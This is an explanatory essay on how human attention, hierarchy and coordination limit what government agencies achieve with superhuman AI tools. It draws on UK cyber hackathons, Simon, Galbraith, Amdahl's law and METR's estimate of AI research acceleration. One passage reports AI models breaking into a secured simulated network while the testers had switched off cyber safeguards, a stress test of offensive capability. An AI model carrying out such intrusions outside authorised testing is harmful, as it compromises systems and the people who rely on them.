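# How far human organization limits what government agencies can do with superhuman AI tools

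## Agencies, superhuman tools and where people come in

Organization theory is the study of how people in large organizations divide work, pass information and reach decisions. One of its older claims is that organizations exist because a single person can know and compute so little, and that these same human limits restrict what organizations can do. AI gives governments a practical reason to care whether the claim is right. A superhuman tool is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at one kind of task and acts only when people direct it. A government may come to hold hundreds of these tools, which together are called its portfolio. The ceiling is the most that a portfolio can achieve given the people and organization around it, however good the tools become. Scholars and practitioners disagree about how high the ceiling is, what sets it, and whether it will last.

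### From output to effect

In 2026, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) ran weekly hackathons in which government teams used AI models to search the government's public source code for security flaws. GC3 is a partnership between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 UK Government case study, reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding.

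It is debatable whether those models were superhuman at the job. They traced weaknesses across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanning programs cannot do, but the government also credits human expertise with much of the best work. A better tool's findings would still have to go through the same steps, at least until someone automated some of them.

One finding concerned GitHub Actions, a feature of the code-hosting site GitHub that automatically runs tasks such as testing and deployment. In a repository behind a key government digital service, an outsider could trigger one of these workflows by posting a specially structured comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The workflow copied text from the comment into its deployment settings and then executed it. GitHub's usual protections covered pull requests from strangers but not comments, so the outsider's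 text would run as a program with access to secret keys, which might give access to the rest of the repository.

Six steps lead from a flaw like this to a safer service. The government reports the outcome for this flaw but describes the middle steps only for the teams in general, so the account below draws partly on that general description.

People first have to specify what they want from a tool. GC3 chose public code, partly because it had already been scrutinized before release and the teams could share it with AI companies after little further review. Each team then had to decide which repositories were worth searching and how to instruct the models. Poorly scoped runs wasted tokens on low-value targets.

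The output was a candidate finding, in effect a claim that a particular workflow would run a stranger's text. The next step was to check whether that output was correct and fit for use. One team ran every repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member still read every line, confirmed the exposure and dealt with the false positives before anything went further.

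Somebody then had to reconcile the finding with everything else the organisation knew. Another team fed the results of conventional scanners to its models and had separate agents combine individual findings into possible attack paths, since two minor flaws can add up to a serious one. Some findings were already known, and other defences already contained them. All this is interface cost, the effort of turning what one person, office or tool produces into something the next can use. It rises when sources disagree. For example, a superhuman forecasting tool might rank the GitHub flaw far lower than the flaw-finding tool did, and an official would have to work out why.

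In the last two steps, decision and action, departments ranked the surviving findings using their existing frameworks, chose which to repair first, and passed those to the people who write, review and install repairs. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them, and repairs still had to go through processes built around people. If a security engineer took half a day to check each finding (an illustrative guess), 407 findings would take about 200 working days, most of one person's year.

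### What the tools can already do

GC3's teams used models from the first half of 2026. Results from later that year more strongly support the premise of superhuman tools.

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and gave them to AI agents, which are models with software that lets them search the web and run programs. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at a cost of $116 for the whole set, or $2.33 a problem.

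The difficulty of checking answers and specifying questions in the experiment matters as much for government as the score does. The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but after going back to the experts who had supplied the problems, it found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. When a superhuman tool disagrees with the best available human answer, the human answer may therefore be the less reliable one. To make grading automatic, the team also rewrote questions so that each had a numerical answer that nobody could guess, yet a later analysis found two questions that did not specify which conventions to use.

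Chandra and colleagues also think that people are still needed to choose what to calculate. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier, equally interesting one. When asked to invent problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The team presents this as an impression and has not measured it.

The other result comes from GC3's own field. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded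 in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best model had succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts on an easier network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours.

The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A network with defenders on duty would presumably be harder to hack.

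Success in both tests meant getting a right answer or compromising a network, and neither required another office's agreement. Government work is seldom like that, and most scholars begin with an explanation for this that is about seventy years old.

### Bounded rationality and attention

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, called this explanation bounded rationality. His idea was that people decide with limited knowledge, time and computing power, and so settle for good enough. He meant it to replace the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his stated aim in 1955, a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have.

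In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described how such a person chooses. The decision maker has to search for options, and takes the first one that meets his or her aspiration for how good it should be. Simon called this satisficing. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. If superhuman tools make good options plentiful, government officials may therefore come to expect more of each decision and spend no less time on it.

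Organizations also replace a large, vague goal with smaller ones that people can observe and measure. They split a decision among specialists and coordinate their work through channels of communication and authority. Simon concluded that the elaborate organizations of modern production and government make sense only as a way to cope with the limits on what people can comprehend and compute.

Agencies also have organizational problems of their own, and Simon saw one in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook economic method was to compare what an extra dollar would buy on each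 side. They couldn't do this because nobody could measure it, and because the public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Even a tool better than any economist could not have computed the best split until someone decided what the playgrounds were for.

Attention is the part of bounded rationality that most directly affects a portfolio. It means the hours of careful thought that officials can give to what reaches them. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, treat its scarcity as a defining feature of bounded rationality and quote Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention". Reading takes time, so readers' time becomes scarcer when information is easier to produce. In the same essay, Simon proposed a test of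 whether a new information system relieves the shortage. The system must condense, taking in more information than it passes on, so that others have less to read.

Much of what looks like bureaucracy steers attention. Officials learn from a job description what to look at and, by omission, what to ignore. Accounting reports also steer attention. In a 1954 study of seven organizations, Simon and his collaborators distinguished between using figures to keep score ("Am I doing well or badly?") and using the same figures to decide which problems to look into. Managers who use figures for the second purpose look only at what is out of line.

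In 1958 Simon and his colleague James March wrote that organizations could have no stable structure without bounds on rationality. Superhuman AI tools might dissolve that structure by loosening the bounds. They might also leave it in place, because each tool loosens the bounds for only one kind of task, and the officials who receive the results have no more hours in the day than before.

### Galbraith's model of overload

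In *Organization Design*, Galbraith (1974) used Simon's theory of cognitive limits to ask why uncertain work calls for a different form of organization from predictable work. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. The wider the gap, the more information people must handle during the work. An agency that understands a task completely can plan it in advance and then just carry out the plan.

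His model starts with rules, the form of coordination that takes the least effort. GC3 might have a rule that departments repair critical flaws in public-facing services before anything else, and nobody needs to consult anyone about cases that fit it. An exception is a case that no rule or plan covers, and it must go up to a superior. Suppose the repair would take a benefits system offline on the day it pays people. Neither the security engineer nor the benefits manager can weigh that alone, so the case goes up until it reaches someone with authority over both concerns. This works well while exceptions are rare. As they multiply, superiors set targets, such as clearing all critical flaws within two weeks, and let subordinates decide how to meet them, so that only missed targets come back up.

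Superiors become overloaded when exceptions arrive faster than they can settle them. Each superior can serve only so many subordinates, a number that span-of-control formulas are meant to estimate. When cases queue, the people who sent them up either wait or go ahead without an answer.

Superhuman tools can raise or lower the number of exceptions. If a tool finds 400 flaws where a department knew of 40, staff will refer more cases to their managers. But officials can write a rule in advance if a tool reliably predicts which repairs will break a service, and engineers can then handle those cases themselves. Galbraith's model does not show which effect is larger.

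He offered four remedies for overload. The examples below apply them to GC3's kind of work; GC3 does not describe itself in these terms.

Slack means accepting a lower standard so that fewer cases become exceptions. If departments have ninety days to repair a moderate flaw instead of the previous thirty, they miss fewer deadlines and send fewer requests to higher levels, but services stay exposed for longer.

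A self-contained unit has everything it needs to finish a job, so it rarely depends on others. A department with its own models, its own security engineers and the authority to install its own repairs can deal with the GitHub flaw without involving the centre. GC3 moved partly in this direction when it gave teams access to models and let them build their own tooling. But such units duplicate one another's work and lose some of the benefit of shared specialists.

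Slack and self-contained units reduce the amount of information that has to move. Galbraith's other remedies increase the amount that the organization can handle.

A vertical information system collects facts from below and delivers them to decision makers faster and more often than the ordinary chain of reports. The team with six AI agents built a small one, in which the last agent wrote a summary. Galbraith warned that more information, more often, may overload the decision maker. The investment is worthwhile only if the decision maker's capacity grows too, through assistants, computers or some combination of people and machines. Fifty years later, GC3's teams drew much the same lesson, that low-confidence findings should be filtered out before a person sees them.

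Lateral relations let people in different departments settle a matter without referring it to their superiors. They range from a telephone call between two engineers, through liaison officers and temporary task forces, to permanent teams and managers whose whole job is to integrate the work of several departments. For example, GC3's weekly sessions bring departmental teams into a room with specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. This remedy takes up the participants' time, which the agency was already short of.

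In Galbraith's account, an organization that chooses none of the four ends up with slack anyway. Deadlines slip and standards fall until people can handle the work. An overloaded agency therefore rarely stops working. It looks like one doing somewhat less than it could, which makes the ceiling hard to see from outside.

### Three things "ceiling" can mean

People who argue about the ceiling often have different quantities in mind, such as how many outputs an agency can act on and what share it leaves unused. Suppose an agency's tools produce N useful outputs a day and its officials can check, decide and act on C of them, with N larger than C. Then C outputs take effect each day, and a share of 1 − C/N goes unused. With N = 100 and C = 15, 85% goes unused. If better tools raise N to 1,000 and C stays at 15, the unused share rises to 98.5% and the agency still acts on 15 outputs a day.

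Waste is the least alarming of the three meanings. If the tools rank their outputs well, the 15 that officials handle are the ones that matter, and the rest have little value. If the tools rank them poorly, the ignored 85% could include a flaw that shuts down a hospital. Counting the ignored outputs doesn't show which is the case.

A limit on speed, by contrast, does harm only when findings lose their value while they wait. At 15 a day, the agency clears a single batch of 407 findings in 28 working days. Some findings can't wait that long, such as a flaw that attackers will discover within a week. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall gain in speed when only part of a job gets faster. Speed here means the number of outputs in a given time, regardless of their value. Better tools may make each of the 15 far more valuable, so the agency may achieve more even if C stays fixed.

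In the strongest sense, a limit is absolute, and the agency would never reach the result however long it had. A reform might require someone to understand and fit together more than any group of officials can hold in mind, or circumstances might change faster than the officials can agree. Evidence of waste or delay does not show that such a limit exists, although writers on the subject sometimes treat it as if it did.

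### Three views

Some argue that people and hierarchy are the limit, because officials must understand and approve what the tools produce. On this view, C can rise only slowly however large N becomes. Others argue that AI can do the organization's own information work, including much of the checking, reconciling and routing, so C could grow along with N. Still others argue that the limit is law, incentives and rivalry between agencies. They hold that even an agency with attention to spare would leave good outputs unused if it lacked the authority or a reason to act on them.

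## The view that people and hierarchy set the ceiling

The case that people set the ceiling begins with arithmetic. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the work that the processors can share. Amdahl's law applies the point to any job. If tools take over a share p of the work and do it N times as fast, the whole job gets faster by

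speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Suppose an official in an audit office spends one hour deciding what to look for and judging the result of an inquiry, and searching the records takes another nine. A tool that searches ten times as fast makes the whole inquiry 5.3 times as fast. At 100 times the search speed, the inquiry is 9.2 times as fast, and at 1,000 times it is 9.9 times as fast. The gain never reaches tenfold because the official still spends an hour, and the same limit applies to any task in which people keep 10% of the work.

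The limit of 10 may be too generous, because tools also create work. If writing instructions and dismissing false alarms add half an hour to each inquiry, the limit drops to 6.7. But Amdahl's law only gives the limit for a given human share of the work, and that share need not stay at 10%. If a tool also did most of the judging and left the official six minutes of work, the limit would rise to 100.

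In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The audit office could keep its inquiry at ten hours and have the tool spend nine of them on 100 times as many records. That work used to take 901 hours, so the gain is 90-fold, and it would keep rising with the tool's speed. This works only if the official's part still takes one hour. If 100 times as many records turn up 100 times as many suspicious payments, and someone has to look into each, the official's work grows too. Something like this happened at the UK's cyber hackathons, where agents produced candidate flaws faster than staff could validate them.

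### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort grows with the rest of the work. Liang's model treats a task as a series of E decisions and counts four kinds of human effort: specifying the task, checking the work, correcting errors, and splitting the task into pieces a tool can handle.

The model's central quantity is novelty (ν), the share of decisions on which the tool cannot reliably predict what the person wants. A decision can be novel in this sense and still be easy. For example, a tool that repairs code better than any engineer may be unable to tell whether a department would rather take a benefits service offline on Sunday night to fix a flaw or leave the flaw in place until the end of the month.

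A person has to supply the missing intention for each novel decision, so specification grows with the size of the task. Checking grows too, because any meaningful check covers at least some fraction of the output. Correction grows because small errors add up. If a tool gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person must look in about every 22 steps. At 95% reliability, it is every four steps. A more reliable tool allows longer gaps, but a job twice as long still needs twice as many looks. Adding everything up gives

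human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and splitting. Better tools shrink the numbers in the bracket but leave E alone. In Liang's terms, they lower the cost of a task but not the way that cost grows with the task's size.

Liang simulated tasks with up to 5,000 decisions. Specifying a novel decision took one unit of human effort, and correcting an error took two. When 30% of decisions were novel and the tool got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, people put in 0.84 units per decision. With a more capable tool that got 99% and 70% right, caught 80% of its own errors and needed less checking, they put in 0.36 units.

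Most of that 0.36 comes from specification, because Liang kept novelty at 30% for the better tool. Even perfect execution could not have lowered the figure below 0.30. But a better tool might also predict what people want more accurately. In a separate simulation, effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when the tool could infer none of the person's intentions to 0.06 when it could infer 99% of them.

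None of this is evidence that human effort grows in proportion to the task, because Liang assumes that a fixed share of decisions is novel and that each takes a fixed amount of effort. Liang calls the resulting sum "essentially bookkeeping", and the simulations assign numbers to these assumptions. Liang finds more substance in another result, that there is no middle ground. Either all four sources of human effort disappear and people do almost nothing, or effort keeps growing with the task. Liang also says this prediction is the one most likely to be wrong.

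Proportional growth would not create a ceiling by itself, either. If a unit of effort is an hour, officials with 1,000 hours can direct about 1,200 decisions at 0.84 hours each, 2,800 at 0.36 and nearly 17,000 at 0.06. A ceiling can hold however good the tools become only if each decision requires a minimum effort that better tools can't reduce.

Liang describes several ways the model could fail. One instruction can settle many later decisions, as when a minister rules that no repair may interrupt a benefit payment. Liang expects this to reduce effort by a constant factor, possibly a large one, but concedes that it might also make effort grow more slowly than the task. Tests for code and proofs in mathematics could cut human checking to a small fixed amount. A tool might also learn an official's preferences over time. If the chance that a decision needs the official is one in ten at the tenth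 decision, one in a hundred at the hundredth, and so on, the official settles about nine of 5,000 decisions, compared with 1,500 if the chance stays at 30%. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no system yet did this. An AI with its own aims would need no instructions, but it would not count as a superhuman tool.

Some tasks need hardly any direction even now. Liang imagines telling an AI to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction fits in one sentence, and the accounts show whether it worked. But people discover many of their preferences only when they see a proposal. They may not want an app that is legally doubtful or collapses after six months. Public goals have many such hidden conditions. A minister who asks for a plan to halve the wait for disability benefits may first get one that refuses more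 claims without a hearing, then one that takes staff away from pensions.

Liang's evidence comes mainly from software teams in 2025. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on code they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being new to the AI, so that instructing and checking it took more time than it saved.

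Those tools are now old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 to speed up a program that trains AI. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That fits Liang's claim that better tools reduce the human effort a given task takes. But a pilot on one task of fixed size can't show how that effort grows as tasks get bigger.

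### Bigger teams

Few government tasks belong to one official, so Liang extends the model to n people whose tools multiply each person's output by τ. More people share out the work, but each must stay consistent with the others and absorb what they produce, and faster tools give them more to absorb. The time to finish is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn.

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the effort needed to keep an extra person's intentions in line with everyone else's, and γ is the effort needed to combine that person's output with the rest. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with tools that multiply output tenfold. The time to finish falls much less, from 100 units to 55.

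This comes closer to a real ceiling than the result for a single person. If τ keeps rising and Liang's other figures follow the same pattern, the finishing time levels off at about 45 units because of γ, an interface overhead that faster tools don't reduce. However, the formula includes coordination overhead even for a lone worker, who has nobody to coordinate with. An agency could therefore avoid the limit by giving the whole job to one official with very good tools, unless the job needed both a security engineer and a benefits manager, each with authority over part of it. The figure of 45 is only an example, because Liang chose the values of β and γ for illustration.

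### How many issues a government can attend to

Liang's teams work on tasks that somebody has already chosen, but governments also have to choose which problems to work on. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who built on Simon's work, argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments can attend to only a few issues at once. The US government deals with thousands of matters in parallel by leaving each to specialists in an agency and a congressional committee. But a major change of policy usually needs the president or Congress as a whole, and they take up issues more or less one at a time. Most problems wait while evidence about them accumulates, and policy may change abruptly when a crisis or a campaign pushes one to the top of the agenda.

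Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in the federal budget. They measured yearly changes in each category of spending after the Second World War, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny, and there were fewer moderate changes and far more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. The changes should roughly follow a bell curve if a government weighs many independent pieces of information and responds to each in proportion. Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues later found a similar pattern in other countries' budgets.

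Scarce attention would produce this pattern, but so would rules that make budgets hard to change until pressure becomes overwhelming. Jones and Baumgartner gave weight to both, and we can't tell them apart from the shape of the curve. If scarce attention is an important part of the explanation, tools that each detect a neglected problem would give leaders more to read, but a cabinet committee would still take up the same number of issues a year. Better tools could help it pick the right ones.

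### Summaries, trade-offs and mutual adjustment

Senior officials know most of their agency's work only through summaries. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi start from this point in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the term coarse-graining for a simplified description that keeps some features of a situation and drops the rest. Nobody could govern millions of people without such descriptions. Prices, census categories and inflation figures are coarse-grainings, and Farrell and Shalizi argue that a language model's output is one too.

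Details that a summary omits can matter a lot to someone. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could buy from farmers and mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system hurt them.

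The same problem affects any tool that condenses information. Farrell and Shalizi argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases, and that the model may not flag those cases. A tool that summarizes thousands of public comments on a proposed rule may capture the common complaints and lose the single comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of. Better AI is more likely to weaken this part of their case than any other. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, so the best models can solve new problems. But noticing one odd comment among many ordinary ones is a different skill, because physicists had already picked out those problems and stated them carefully.

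Their argument about conflicting goals depends much less on how good the tools are. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An optimizer needs a measure of success, and in cases like these people disagree about the measure. Simon found the same difficulty in Milwaukee's playgrounds.

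People need not decide every case, since a minister could settle a trade-off once and let AI tools apply the ruling to ten thousand cases. Farrell and Shalizi, like Simon, would answer that officials at every level keep revising both goals and means as they meet cases that the general ruling fits badly. How much human work remains depends on how often that happens, which none of the three estimates.

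Farrell and Shalizi also object to picturing an agency as a machine for carrying out orders. In 1965 the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared coordination to an iceberg. Command from the centre is the visible part, and below it officials constantly adjust to one another without anyone directing them. Junior officials also adapt orders to local conditions that their superiors know nothing about. Tools that carried out the centre's orders perfectly would prevent some disobedience, but they would also remove some of these useful corrections. Farrell and Shalizi are arguing partly against Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who expect general AI to overcome many of the limits that Simon described.

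Reports from subordinates would also remain unreliable. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders turn to AI-written assessments, subordinates can influence the documents the AI reads.

Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI will ease some coordination problems, for example by bringing together records scattered across field offices and translating between the vocabularies of different armed services. They decline to make strong predictions, and offer only a hesitant bet that officials will find AI-equipped bureaucracy harder to control than either its critics or its supporters expect. They give reasons why some human judgment will remain in government, but do not show that the amount must grow as the tools produce more.

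### The pace of organizational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a claim about timing, which is easier to defend than a claim that the limit is permanent. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects on society more than any shortage of capability does. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet, both transformative and, in their sense, normal.

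Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and six of trials, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six, which is Amdahl's law again. Kapoor and colleagues think it is a mistake to stop there, as many people do. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. On their account, an organizational limit is real at any given moment, but people can change it.

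The essay announces a new research organization and its agenda, so it asserts the claim about pace more than it demonstrates it. Its most concrete evidence is that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents, which the essay cites as a sign of a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. If the gap is growing, agencies with open-ended work would have to rely on people for longer, but because of the tools' weaknesses rather than the agencies' own.

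### Anthropic as a test

If human attention and coordination set a low ceiling, an organization that already uses AI heavily should be reaching it. Anthropic is the best-documented case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

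Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate of the speed-up as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

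The researchers may have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's abilities depend on both training computing power and better methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because new ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

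By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in labour would mean that at most a tenth of the researchers' former work still took as long as before. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that specification and checking use up most of the labour the tools save.

Cotra's figure depends heavily on how much computing power Anthropic added. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would buy more computing power for them, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

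A doubling is also compatible with a fairly tight human limit. A reader responding to a July 2026 post by METR's Thomas Kwa worked through a case in which researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work that can't go any faster. If coding became instant, they could put all their time into the other work and get exactly twice as much done. An organization in that position could not speed up beyond that doubling.

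Whether Anthropic is near such a point is therefore more informative than the doubling itself. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the result rules out the strongest claims that bottlenecks would stop AI from speeding up research, though a shortage of computing power could still slow it later. Davidson is writing about computing power rather than people's attention, but a severe shortage of either should have prevented the doubling.

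The Anthropic estimate is evidence against a ceiling so low that it cancels out most of what AI adds. It is much weaker evidence about a benefits agency, because Anthropic's researchers can test a new method by seeing whether the model scores higher, and they seldom need another organization's consent to adopt it. METR also measured how fast the models improved, not how people spent their hours. The estimate would therefore be the same whether Anthropic's staff learned to direct more work with the same attention or let AI agents do more without checking it.

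## The view that AI can do the organization's own information work

Simon's limits are limits of people, and the strongest case against a low ceiling on what agencies can do with AI is that AI systems don't share them. Simon judged an information system by whether it condenses information, and a machine could do that as well as a clerk. If AI tools can do the reading, sorting and forwarding inside an agency, the agency could act on more outputs as its tools produce more.

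A US air-quality rule shows how much of this work there is. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that the latest revision of the limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. At a minute per comment, one person would need about seven years to read them all. Faster reading would not have saved the full three years, because agencies also spend time preparing for lawsuits.

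### Condensing, routing, translating and monitoring

Condensing information most directly eases the shortage of officials' attention. Suppose tools produce 100 useful findings a day and officials can act on 15. If many of the findings share a cause, a tool that groups them into 15 decisions lets officials deal with all 100. Grouping doesn't help if each finding needs its own decision.

AI tools could shorten the time cases spend waiting by routing them better. A security repair that clashes with benefits payment day might sit in four inboxes before reaching someone with authority over both. A tool with a current record of who may decide what could send the case straight to that person, with the payment calendar attached, though the person would still have to settle it.

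Agencies also need a way to act on the cases that AI identifies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a model that detected fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for handling the model's flags.

Translating records between offices reduces the work of sharing information. A security team ranks a flaw by how easily an attacker could use it, while a benefits office wants to know whose payment will be late. Twenty offices would need 190 separate arrangements, one for each pair, and governments often avoid this by imposing a common form that suits no office well. A tool that converted records on demand would let each office keep its own categories, but it could not settle a disagreement about goals, like the one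 over Milwaukee's playgrounds.

Monitoring means finding out whether people carried out an order. A minister who tells departments to fix critical software flaws within two weeks now learns the result mainly from the departments' own reports. A tool could inspect the code directly. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make monitoring of all kinds much cheaper, but they see a danger because many rules work only when officials overlook harmless breaches. For example, human drivers routinely roll through stop signs at empty junctions, but in 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that did the same. An agency that detects every departure from its orders will find many sensible ones, and someone has to decide which to allow.

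### Two designs for an automated agency

Bullock and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole agencies. They assume AI that is more general than a superhuman tool and performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They treat bounded rationality as a weakness of human staff that such AI could overcome.

One of their designs is a single system that handles every task through one interface. It would run copies of itself in parallel, share information among them and adjust the workflow to each task. The design extends what scholars call system-level bureaucracy, in which decisions are centralized and routine and few front-line officials use their own judgment. Offices would need little effort to coordinate with each other, because there would be few separate offices.

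The other design, from Bullock and colleagues, starts with the German sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy, a hierarchy of posts with defined responsibilities, written records and trained staff. An AI agent would fill each post and weigh explicit factors using logic and statistics. The agents would then treat similar cases alike, which human officials often fail to do.

The single system would save more effort, but the agents in separate posts would be easier to inspect because each decision would come from an identifiable agent. Both designs still need someone to supply the criteria.

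People also make the final decision in the paper's most detailed example, in which a group of AI agents does a policy analyst's job. One agent reviews licensing rules, another checks case law, and a third contacts outsiders for data. The system merges their results into a recommendation, which a human administrator approves or rejects. How much such a government agency could achieve would depend on how many recommendations its administrators could responsibly approve.

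More capable tools might also change what an agency pays attention to. The US tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It audits them often, partly because fixed rules are enough to check their simple returns. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to handle the complicated returns of the rich and to be less likely to start an audit over a minor discrepancy.

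They also speculate that AI agents from different agencies might share information and negotiate budgets, and that there might be fewer principal-agent problems, in which people acting on someone else's behalf pursue their own aims. They worry that control could pass to very few people, and that one flawed model used by many agencies could repeat a harmful decision in all of them.

None of this is evidence that either design works. When the paper appeared, one of the better AI agents could solve 49% of the problems on a standard test of software repair. Models have improved greatly since then, which supports the paper's assumption about their ability but doesn't show that an agency built around them would run well.

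### Orders and oversight

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's command passes through chains of managers and "each time it loses some fidelity". He predicted that AI will let the executive instruct thousands or millions of agents at once, and that all of them will obey. Ball linked this to the theory of the unitary executive, under which the president personally holds all the powers of the executive branch, and suggested that AI might make such a presidency more feasible than anyone had imagined. Farrell and Shalizi quote Ball's claim in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

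Losses compound as an order passes through each layer, so removing layers should help even if the remaining links get no better. But passing an order on accurately is less useful when the order is vague. Agents could apply a change in a payment rate from £90 to £95 everywhere overnight, because it needs little interpretation. An order to "cut the backlog" could mean many things. A chain of managers may distort it, but some of them will also ask what the minister meant. If a million agents acted on the same wrong guess, they would do more damage than one confused department.

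Nicholas Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow. Caputo's essay, quoted in Broughel's *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". On this definition, AI can improve each function without replacing the institution. Broughel replies that incentives may hold agencies back more than poor information does.

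Caputo's longer article extends the argument to the courts and legislators who oversee agencies, and who also have limited time and knowledge. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo calls the underlying problem the capability-accountability trap. As agencies gain expertise to deal with new technology, their decisions become harder for anyone else to judge. In response, the law has required records and reasons, which have piled up until they too are hard to follow.

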